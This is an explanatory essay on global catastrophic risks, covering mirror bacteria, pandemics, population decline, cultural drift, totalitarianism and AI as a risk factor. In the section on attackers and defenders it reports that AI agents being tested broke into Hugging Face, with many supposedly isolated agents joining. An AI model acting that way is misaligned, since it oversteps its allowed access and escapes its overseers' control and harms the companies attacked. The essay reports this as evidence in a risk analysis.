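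Most official advice draws the line between single mirror molecules and anything that can reproduce itself. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on a meeting of experts in January 2025, calls for a clear distinction between them. WHO takes a similar position, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* says international guardrails should be in place well before the technology becomes possible. Time for this is limited, because scientists have already begun early work towards mirror bacteria, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

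Binding rules are much rarer than advice. The American policy of July 2026 mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote, which counts creating them as dangerous gain-of-function research that federal agencies can't fund. According to another footnote, stopping all such research in the country, including privately funded work, would take further legislation. Eleven days after the policy came out, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, wrote that governments had not yet articulated policy responses. They may have finished writing before the policy appeared, or they may not have considered a footnote a policy response. According to 虎嗅网, no government has banned mirror-life research by law.

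*Mirror Life*, from the American research organisation RAND, goes further and sets the goal of preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. It argues that the usual approach of watching a technology and managing its harms can't work, because knowledge of how to make a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* explains that the strategy depends on openness and cooperation with China, since an alliance that excluded rivals might provoke them to compete. But even willing governments would have trouble deciding which research to restrict. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to do this, particularly when work on ordinary synthetic cells could bring mirror cells closer.

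Mirror life suggests that people can recognise a black ball before they draw it. It looked like a type 0 vulnerability, a worthwhile scientific goal with a hidden danger, and the people pursuing it found the danger in time. Bostrom allows for this by supposing that the balls in the urn have different textures, which give some clue to their colour before anyone draws them.

The warning against making mirror organisms is less impressive as evidence of scientists' self-control, because they have given up very little so far. Two microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, proposed three questions to ask before any very dangerous experiment, and concluded in June 2026 that mirror organisms fail the test. In *More tedium to call out*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longstanding critic of risky experiments, argues that gain-of-function research, which he says the pair have long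 defended, fails it too. Scientists may find it easier to give up something nobody has made than research their careers depend on. The unilateralist's curse also still applies, since a single capable laboratory that disagreed with the warning could ignore it.

### Why killing everyone is much harder

An epidemic usually ends before it has reached everybody. In the standard textbook model, if each infected person at first infects R others and nobody takes any precautions, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies

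z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

When R is 3, about 94% of people are eventually infected. If the disease killed 90% of them, 85% of humanity would die, and well over a billion people would survive. This would be by far the worst event in history, but it wouldn't be extinction. Even if only one person in a thousand survived, 8 million people would remain, roughly as many as lived just before the invention of farming.

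The model also leaves out most of what would protect people. They would isolate themselves, close roads and turn back ships. Some already live on remote islands or at Antarctic stations. Immune systems differ, so some people will usually resist a disease that kills nearly everyone else. Pathogens can also become less deadly as they spread. The Australian government released the myxoma virus in 1950 to kill wild rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because infected rabbits that lived longer infected more of the others. The surviving rabbits also passed on their resistance, and Australia still has many rabbits.

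An attacker would have to overcome all of these obstacles at once to kill everyone, but not to kill millions. Fewer attackers would want to kill everyone, too, because terrorists usually want some group to survive and win, and a government has little use for a weapon that would kill its own people. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century, which is higher than this argument might suggest, but other specialists think the risk is much lower.

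Disease can wipe out a species, however. A fungus that attacks the skin of amphibians has probably driven about 90 species extinct since the mid-twentieth century. It can survive in water and in species that tolerate it, so it doesn't die out when one kind of frog becomes rare. This is why mirror bacteria worry people who otherwise doubt that disease could cause human extinction. An organism that could live in soil and water wouldn't need to pass from person to person, so avoiding other people would offer little protection.

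### Which defences would help

The best defences work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet, whether they spread from bats, escape in an accident or are released by terrorists. If each case of a disease infects three others, and cleaner indoor air cuts transmission by 40%, each case infects 1.8. If good masks cut the remaining transmission by 40%, that falls to 1.08, and a third, equally effective measure would lower it to 0.65. The epidemic would then shrink, although no single measure would have stopped it.

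Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow fast at first. If cases double every three days, an outbreak detected thirty days sooner has about a thousandth as many cases. Testing wastewater could provide some of that time. It would help only if officials acted on the result, and because of Covid, they have many reasons to fear a false alarm.

Prevention is cheaper still. The Straits Times, like Bostrom, favours checks on orders for synthetic genetic material. Many of the larger suppliers have made such checks voluntarily since 2009, but a dangerous customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Laboratories could also report accidents and near misses without fear of punishment, as airline pilots do in many countries, which would replace some of the guesswork about how often pathogens escape. None of this would be much use against a mirror bacterium that had already spread,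 which is why RAND calls prevention the only reliable defence against one.

Clean air is probably the most neglected of these defences. It would be worth having even if nobody ever engineered a pathogen, because it would also reduce colds and influenza. But the owner of a building pays for the filters, while visitors and their families get most of the benefit. Cities in the nineteenth century had the same problem with water. No household could clean a river alone, so governments eventually built sewers and made everyone pay. London had suffered three cholera epidemics by 1858, but Parliament approved the money for its sewers only that summer, when the smell of the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament.

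## Stagnation, population decline and permanent misrule

A nuclear war or a pandemic would do most of its damage within a few years. Humanity could also ruin its prospects gradually, if technological progress stopped, if the population shrank for centuries, or if a bad government or set of values became impossible to remove. Most of these outcomes would kill less than a tenth of humanity, so they would not count as global catastrophes. They could still be existential catastrophes if people could never recover from them.

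### Why standing still could be dangerous

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a halt to technological progress could leave humanity stuck at a dangerous stage. People can already build nuclear weapons and may soon be able to design pandemics, but don't yet have good defences against either. He compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without a rope, who can't make herself safe by stopping halfway. If technology had stopped in the 1920s, for example, people would have had to choose between giving up industry and burning coal and oil until they ran out, because nobody had yet invented solar panels or nuclear reactors.

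The longer a halt lasted, the more background risk would build up, but the halt would also stop people from inventing new weapons. In Bostrom's urn metaphor, nobody would draw any more balls, black or white. The worst time to stop would be just after it became easy to design a pandemic and just before cheap defences arrived. Stopping today might be safer, since a biological attack still takes considerable skill. Governments could still reduce the risk without inventing anything, by dismantling warheads or putting air filters in public buildings. Stagnation is therefore not always more dangerous than progress. Economists have modelled this trade-off formally.

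MacAskill also worries that stagnation would make people's values worse. In a passage quoted in Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), he suggests that a society without growth has less economic reason to encourage critical thinking, so values that favour hierarchy and conformity would spread. Japan is some evidence against this, since it remains a peaceful democracy even though its economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s and its population has been falling for well over a decade. But modern Japan can still import ideas from the rest of the world. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who largely closed the country to foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s, fits MacAskill's description better. The shoguns enforced a rigid class system, though they also kept the peace for more than two centuries.

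Progress already takes more researchers than it used to. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies and governments hired more researchers, which will be harder in a world with a shrinking population. MacAskill compares such a world to a Switzerland that had to invent everything itself, which would make very slow progress even with excellent universities. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that a future leap in productivity could have different causes from the scientific and industrial revolutions, even if people understood what caused those.

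### Fewer people, fewer ideas

*The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by the economist Charles Jones, models how a falling population would affect growth if growth comes from new ideas. Everyone can use the same idea, such as a recipe for bread, so in the paper's simplest model the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people who might think of something new. In that model, a constant population gets steadily richer forever.

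If the population falls by 1% a year, the growth rate shrinks by 1% of its value every year as well. Growth of 1% this year becomes 0.99% next year, then about 0.98%, and so on. These rates have a finite sum, so income can never exceed

e^(g/η)

times its present level, where g is today's growth rate, η (the Greek letter eta) is the rate at which the population falls, and e is about 2.718. If both rates are 1%, income levels off at about 2.7 times what it is today. It levels off lower still if ideas also get harder to find, as they seem to.

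| Years from now | Population | Income if population is constant | Income if population falls | Income if it falls and ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 140 | 25% | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 5% | 20 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Eventually | 0% | no limit | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Incomes in the table are multiples of today's income per person. The last column uses one of two sets of values that Jones considers realistic. The other set gives a limit of about 1.9.

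An income 60% above today's is not a disaster for the people who have it, but their number keeps falling, which is why Jones calls the outcome the "Empty Planet". Knowledge also stops growing, so if people haven't found a good defence against pandemics by then, they probably never will.

A small population is much less of a problem than a falling one. In the model, if the world's population fell to one billion and stayed there, people would keep having new ideas indefinitely, though more slowly than today. Very small populations may even lose knowledge. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's example of Tasmania, where technology seems to have declined over thousands of years after rising seas cut it off from Australia. But even a world of one billion people would have far more teachers and libraries than Tasmania did.

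Delay can also make the problem permanent in Jones's model. In the version where people choose how many children to have, a society returns to lasting growth if it corrects its low birth rate soon enough. If it waits too long, even a planner who wants the best for everyone will choose to let the population keep falling.

Jones doesn't present this as a forecast. He says artificial intelligence might make up for the missing people, for example. AI would help less if its progress were slow, though modest tools could still make each researcher more productive. Schliesser thinks MacAskill and Jones both neglect a simpler remedy, which is to raise education in the rest of the world to Switzerland's standard.

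Employing a larger share of people in research could postpone stagnation for a long time, though not forever, since the share can't exceed 100%. About one person in a thousand works as a researcher worldwide, compared with nearly one in a hundred in South Korea. A tenfold increase in the worldwide share would offset about 230 years of population decline at 1% a year, if the new researchers were as good as the current ones.

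### Births below replacement

A country needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its population constant without immigration. Jones used United Nations figures from 2019, which gave 1.8 for the United States and 1.7 for China. The UN's 2024 edition lowered these to about 1.6 and 1.0, though some of the Chinese change came from corrections to older data. The same edition put the world average at about 2.25, down from about five in the 1960s. South Korea recorded 0.75 in 2024.

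The UN now expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Five years earlier, it had expected growth to continue until about 2100. In the newer projection, the UN still assumes that birth rates will recover somewhat in the countries where they are lowest.

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that the world should want to avoid a long population decline. The title refers to a graph of world population that rises steeply from about one billion in 1800 and then falls almost as steeply. At the American rate of 1.6 births per woman, each generation is about 24% smaller than the one before. A population of ten billion would shrink to about 660 million after ten generations, or about 300 years.

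Spears and Geruso argue that population decline would come too late to help much with climate change, because countries need to cut emissions decades before the population peaks. This is their reply to the many people who would welcome the decline for the sake of the environment. They also note that air pollution in China fell by about half in the decade after 2013, even as the population grew. They think people benefit from having other people around, because a large population can support a bus route or a drug for a rare disease, as well as more inventors. Their much more controversial claim is that it is good in itself for more people to live good lives.

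Spears and Geruso want the population to stabilise, but they oppose forcing anyone to have children, and Romania illustrates why. In 1966 its Communist government banned most abortions, and the birth rate almost doubled within a year, to 3.7 births per woman. It soon began to fall again as people found ways around the ban, and thousands of women died from illegal abortions. Gentler policies such as child benefits have had modest effects. Spears and Geruso point out that lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 per woman in 26 countries and have not returned to two in any of them.

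The strongest reason for doubt is that nobody can forecast birth rates centuries ahead. In the 1930s many Western demographers expected their countries' populations to shrink, but the baby boom followed. The economic argument is also weaker than it first appears, because the Industrial Revolution began when the world had fewer than a billion people, most of whom couldn't read. A future world of a billion well-educated people might do rather well, though new ideas would be harder to find.

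Low fertility may not be a collective error. It is partly a coordination failure, because parents bear most of the burden of raising a child, while strangers share the benefit if that child invents something. But many people have small families because they want them, and would still want them if they knew Jones's argument. If so, a shrinking population is a side effect of women being able to choose how many children to have, which is a good thing.

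### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson sees low fertility as a symptom of a wider problem he calls cultural drift. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he begins by noting that old people have seen even their culture's deepest values change during their lifetimes. It is unclear why anyone should expect such changes to be improvements.

Hanson argues that for most of history, competition between cultures removed the worst norms, even when nobody understood why they were harmful. The world contained thousands of small cultures with different norms, and a culture that adopted a harmful one might starve, lose a war or lose its members to a more successful neighbour. The online summary *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* explains that this process has weakened over the past few centuries because there are far fewer separate cultures, and less famine and war. Values still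 change, perhaps faster than ever, but competition no longer removes many of the bad ones.

Suppose a culture has a 1% chance in each generation of adopting a ruinous norm. Among a thousand separate cultures, about ten would adopt one in each generation, and their neighbours would eventually replace them. A single global culture would have a 63% chance of adopting such a norm within a hundred generations, and there would be no other culture to replace it.

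Competition still works well for things that people can adopt individually. If a company makes bad phones, customers buy someone else's. Hanson worries about norms that a whole society has to share, such as how long people should study before they marry, or what earns them respect. A couple who marry at twenty and have six children can't easily change what their friends admire. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson as saying that he has lost trust in a culture he deeply loved.

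One reply is that drift has produced many of the changes people are now proudest of. A reader of Hanson's post *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether people would be better off today if their culture had stayed as it was in 1500. Someone from that time would have been horrified by women voting and owning land. When Hanson calls a norm maladaptive, he means that the people who hold it tend to die out or lose power, which doesn't make the norm wrong. Norms that helped a group conquer its neighbours were often terrible for everyone else, and slavery survived centuries of competition between cultures.

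Competition may also have been too slow to do what Hanson thinks it did. In 1995 the anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out to estimate that a useful norm would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Most of the useful changes of the past two centuries spread faster because people imitated successful foreigners or were persuaded by arguments, and both remain possible in a connected world.

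The world is also less uniform than Hanson fears. Schliesser notices that MacAskill describes the present both as having many competing worldviews and as having a single global culture. Both descriptions are partly true, since people in most countries use the same phones and want their children to go to university, but they disagree about religion, free speech and the rights of women.

If low fertility is a self-destructive norm, people who reject it will eventually become more common. Jones mentions the ultraorthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. The Amish in North America number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate there would be eight billion of them in under 300 years, which is not a realistic forecast but shows how quickly a small group can grow. In a 2022 research note, Spears, Geruso and several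 colleagues replied that large families are not enough, because the children also have to stay in the group and have large families themselves, and in most places too few do. Still, a single high-fertility group that keeps its members would be enough to stop a decline eventually.

Hanson accepts that the population decline might end with the descendants of the Amish becoming the majority, but this doesn't comfort him, because they might have little interest in science or in other people's freedom. That would be a great loss to those who value both, though the descendants of the Amish could change their minds too.

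### Why totalitarian states have fallen

Unlike ordinary dictatorships, totalitarian governments want to control how people live and what they believe, as well as to stay in power. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan writes that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to keep power.

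Caplan says in a post on the economics website Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Communists ruled Russia for 74. He asks whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck. If it was luck, a future regime might learn from past mistakes and last much longer.

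According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, totalitarian regimes have fallen to some combination of foreign rivals, resistance at home and problems with succession. Foreign armies ended the rule of Hitler and of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years.

Resistance at home has rarely brought down rulers who were still willing to shoot. The Soviet Union used tanks to put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev declined to send tanks, and the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fell within months.

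Caplan therefore thinks that succession matters most. In a second Econlib post (2010), he argues that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation weren't evil enough to hold on to power. He thinks Stalin would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. A contributor to a later Econlib discussion suggests that successors tend to be milder because a ruthless dictator gets rid of anyone nearly as ruthless, since such people are the most likely to overthrow him. Only gentler candidates are left when he dies. North Korea may have avoided this because power passes from father to son.

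Foreign rivals make succession harder for a totalitarian state. To keep up with them, it has to let some of its people learn foreign science and see how foreigners live, and its future leaders are likely to be among those people. The historian Stephen Kotkin describes an older version of this dilemma on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Peter the Great needed a modern navy to compete with other powers, so he had to import modern industry and skills without losing his autocracy.

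A world government would have no rivals to keep up with. It could isolate everyone, accept slow progress and promote only true believers. Caplan considers this the main political danger. In his chapter he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These estimates imply that he gives political unification at most a one in five chance.

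So far the number of countries has risen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Even the British Empire at its peak covered only about a quarter of the world's land. A shared ideology hasn't united countries either. In the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under Communist governments, but the two largest, China and the Soviet Union, had fought each other on their border in 1969.

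Caplan warns on Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian, though he adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. His warning matters most for people who want stronger international government to prevent other catastrophes. It is a fair objection to a global surveillance system of the kind Bostrom discusses, but a much weaker one to a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, which members can leave.

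### Could misrule last without advanced AI?

80,000 Hours thinks that most plausible routes to permanent totalitarianism, and possibly all of them, depend on advanced AI. A country far ahead in AI might conquer its rivals or intimidate them into obedience. At home, the government could use AI to identify dissidents, and armed robots wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd. It could leave an AI system in charge after the dictator's death. Such a system could make copies of itself and check them for errors, so its goals could stay the same over time.

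The charity multiplies three guesses for the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes this possible, a 25% chance that someone tries, and a 5% chance that they succeed. The result is about 0.3%. The dictator would also need the AI to be aligned with him so that it followed his instructions.

Without AI, a regime would have to keep its own people loyal for generations. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of collapse below 0.07%. A regime with a 1% risk each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand. No modern dictatorship seems close to a yearly risk as low as 0.07%.

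Other technologies could still help a totalitarian state last. Nuclear weapons already protect such a state from the sort of defeat that ended Nazi Germany, and are one reason nobody has invaded North Korea. In an extract reprinted in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan suggests that a regime might use genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the ruling party, or breed citizens for loyalty. That seems a long way off. Genes have some influence on political attitudes, but present tests predict those attitudes very poorly, and a breeding programme would take decades to produce its first adults.

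Institutions can last for centuries without advanced AI. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, MacAskill mentions a charity for poor Scots in London that still exists after 400 years, although many Scots there are now rich. China selected officials by examination for about 1,300 years, with interruptions, and pharaohs ruled Egypt for about 3,000 years.

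Harmful customs have lasted as long as any government. A genetic study by Priya Moorjani and colleagues (2013) found that people of different ancestry in India mixed widely until about 1,900 years ago and then largely stopped, as marriage within one's own group became the rule. The custom outlasted the empires that rose and fell in that time. Caste did not depend on a dictator, so it had no succession problem. It also needed no paid enforcers, because parents who let a child marry outside the group risked being shunned by their neighbours.

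Customs like this can also end quickly. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years, partly because a girl with natural feet was hard to marry off. This was a coordination failure, since a family that stopped alone hurt its daughters' chances of marriage. From the 1890s, reformers set up associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Girls in these families could then expect to find husbands, and within a few decades the practice had largely died out.

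Foreign criticism had helped the reformers to see footbinding as shameful. A world with only one government or culture would lack that kind of outside comparison. MacAskill cites early China, where many schools of philosophy competed for centuries before thought became more rigid under later dynasties. Schliesser points out that historians also call much of that early time the Warring States period, and suggests that the lack of an empire helped keep thought diverse. If he is right, political division protects against lasting misrule even without advanced AI, though it also makes treaties harder to agree and wars more likely.

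### Which losses could be permanent

Stagnation is probably recoverable. A society that has stopped inventing things can start again, as Japan did after 1868. Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, but stagnation would be permanent only if every country failed to restart progress for as long as humanity lasted. A long pause is dangerous mainly because another catastrophe might happen before it ends.

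Population decline is even less likely to end humanity by itself. A population of ten billion, shrinking at the rate implied by 1.6 births per woman, would take about 1,800 years to fall below a thousand. The decline would last that long only if no group anywhere kept having more than two children per woman. Jones's trap can occur in his model, but the model describes a world where everyone makes much the same choices.

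Mistaken values are harder to judge, because people who share a mistake see no need to recover from it. In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, dystopias that a small group enforces, and dystopias that most people want. The third kind, of which caste is an example, could last longest without special technology. But values have always changed, and without advanced AI it is hard to see what would stop that, unless one government controlled everyone's education.

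A totalitarian world government is therefore the most plausible existential catastrophe of the kinds considered here. Without AI it would probably fall eventually, after doing enormous harm. But it would only need to survive until advanced AI arrived, which it could then use to make its rule permanent. A world regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would have a 61% chance of still being in power after 50 years.

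## What AI adds even when it advances slowly

AI's effects would keep growing even if its capabilities stopped improving. Suppose that no later system is ever more capable than the best ones at the end of 2026. Companies, armies and governments would still keep finding new uses for the systems they had, just as factories took decades to make full use of the electric motor.

With AI progress frozen, AI would matter mainly as a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI could make existing dangers worse even if it never reaches human-level general intelligence. They borrow a distinction between misuse (people deliberately use AI to do harm), accidents (a fault makes a system do something harmful) and structural risk (AI changes the conditions in which people make decisions). They describe ways AI could raise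 the risk but don't measure by how much, and they say little about its benefits.

The total risk depends heavily on how much AI raises or lowers the background risk. A background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 4.9% over 50 years. If AI raises the yearly rate by half, the total is 7.2%, and if AI halves the rate, it is 2.5%.

### Faster military decisions

A computer can sort through satellite images and radar tracks much faster than a room of officers, which could make war by mistake less likely. In 1979, NORAD took eight minutes to declare itself confident that an alarm was false. If a program had done the same work in one minute, commanders would have had seven more minutes to think.

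Countries could also use the extra time to launch sooner. If one country's forces can respond within two minutes, its rival has a reason to match that speed, even if both would be safer if they responded more slowly. This coordination failure doesn't require AI to get any better.

Nobody can run experiments on nuclear crises, so the size of this effect is a matter of judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, AI experts and skilled forecasters most often expected major harm from AI to come through errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, with military systems next. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that even the belief in an AI arms race could do harm by making governments less willing to cooperate on other dangers, and more willing to cut corners on safety and fund autonomous weapons. A freeze might calm such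 a race, but only if each side believed the other's AI had stopped improving too.

### Help for attackers and defenders

The figures for crime are better. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses would therefore be about a third lower with slow progress than with rapid progress, but still more than double those of 2025. AI wouldn't cause all of that increase, since online fraud would probably grow without it.

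A freeze in AI progress should gradually favour defenders. An AI system of fixed ability can find only some of the flaws in a program, and the program's owner can use the same system to find and fix them first. But many organisations run old software that nobody maintains, and software updates won't stop criminals from using AI to deceive people.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Existing systems can therefore cause harm that nobody authorised.

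For biological weapons, the main worry is that AI could help dangerous skills spread faster. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from three leading companies, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

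Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though chance could explain the gap. They also got further on average, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

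This is good evidence that chatbots did not turn novices into virologists in 2025, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. A freeze at the end of 2026 would preserve better models than those in the trial, and people would have years to learn to use them.

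Expert forecasts were more alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity on the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts forecast only that year. The last column below assumes that the annual chance stays the same for 50 years, as it might if AI stopped improving.

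| Situation | Median expert's chance for 2028 | If it stayed the same for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 14% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 53% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 47% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% | 18% |

Most respondents thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk is now about five times the baseline.

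Later evidence makes that hard to believe. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak and nine raised it. The median estimate of the annual risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

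The trial seems a better guide than a written test to how much AI might help unskilled attackers. It measured whether beginners could use their knowledge at a laboratory bench, which is closer to what an attacker would need than knowledge alone. But it provides little evidence about how much AI might help a trained biologist.

These forecasts also cover disasters much smaller than a global catastrophe. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would have to be 8,000 times deadlier to kill a tenth of humanity. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1% if it enabled another tenth of science and engineering graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks. That would mean about 12,000 more deaths a year on average, or roughly 1.4 million per additional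 epidemic.

### Changing what people believe

AI could also affect collective decisions by changing what people think is true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. The team was mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

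AI changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers.

AI did better mainly because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Messages with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were accurate. People could barely tell when a persuader's information was false.

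Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the same people again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers, most of whom were willing to argue with a stranger for about 15 minutes, so a campaign that sends messages to busy voters would probably achieve less.

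In the frozen world, AI would be no more persuasive in a single conversation, but people would have many more conversations with it. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Rival campaigns might cancel each other out if both used AI. A greater danger is that most people might consult the same few models and learn the same mistakes, as voters do when they copy an opinion leader. But some models in the experiments made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, so wide use of AI could also leave people better informed.

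### Small harms that add up

None of these effects looks catastrophic on its own, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, argues that together they might be. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Most writers instead imagine one overwhelming event, such as a takeover.

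Hospitals could use AI to manage with fewer spare nurses, and food companies could use it to manage with nearly empty warehouses, while fake videos made with AI could lead people to doubt official announcements. Each of these changes would be tolerable in a normal year. But in an influenza pandemic that the country could once have handled, there would be too few nurses, shops would run out of food, and many people would ignore the health ministry.

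The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that AI systems that had stopped improving could still weaken the institutions that used them. She is criticising the idea, in the work of Cappelen and colleagues, that a technical plateau would protect humanity from AI. She compares the risk to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had gradually reduced the cash they kept in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the early problems didn't lead to stricter rules, and the whole system became fragile.

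Small risks are also hard to regulate. If a thousand uses of AI each add a 0.01% chance of disaster, no single use seems worth banning, but together they add a 9.5% chance. Vredenburgh points out that a rule against serious risks would allow all of these uses if officials judged them separately, but might forbid them if officials judged them as a group.

The best reply to the argument that AI slowly weakens a country is that institutions adapt. Suppose a country can absorb any shock up to strength R, and the yearly chance of a stronger one is 1/R². If R is 10, the risk is 1% a year. If AI reduces R by 2% every year, the risk is 1.04% after one year, an increase too small to notice, but about 4% after 34 years. If the country repairs the damage as fast as it occurs, the risk stays at 1%. The risk therefore depends on whether repair keeps up with the damage, which should be easier if AI stops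 changing.

Governments sometimes repair their institutions. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks began to run regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a sudden shock. Governments could run similar tests on power grids or hospitals that rely on AI. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The median expert in the institute's survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Such an event would be a warning, and some of the forecasters expected warnings like it to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a global catastrophe.

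But the stress tests came only after a crisis, and safeguards can lapse once people stop worrying. In 2018 the United States relaxed its rules for medium-sized banks. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023, though the tests might not have revealed its problem anyway.

AI could plausibly make some countries more fragile, but nobody has measured how much. A global catastrophe is less plausible, because countries have different institutions and some would probably cope. That protection would be weaker if they all depended on the same few AI models.

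### Which catastrophes to blame on AI

Once AI is widely used, it is hard to tell which dangers come from AI and which from people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert attributes 67% of the risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and still about 30% if it is slow.

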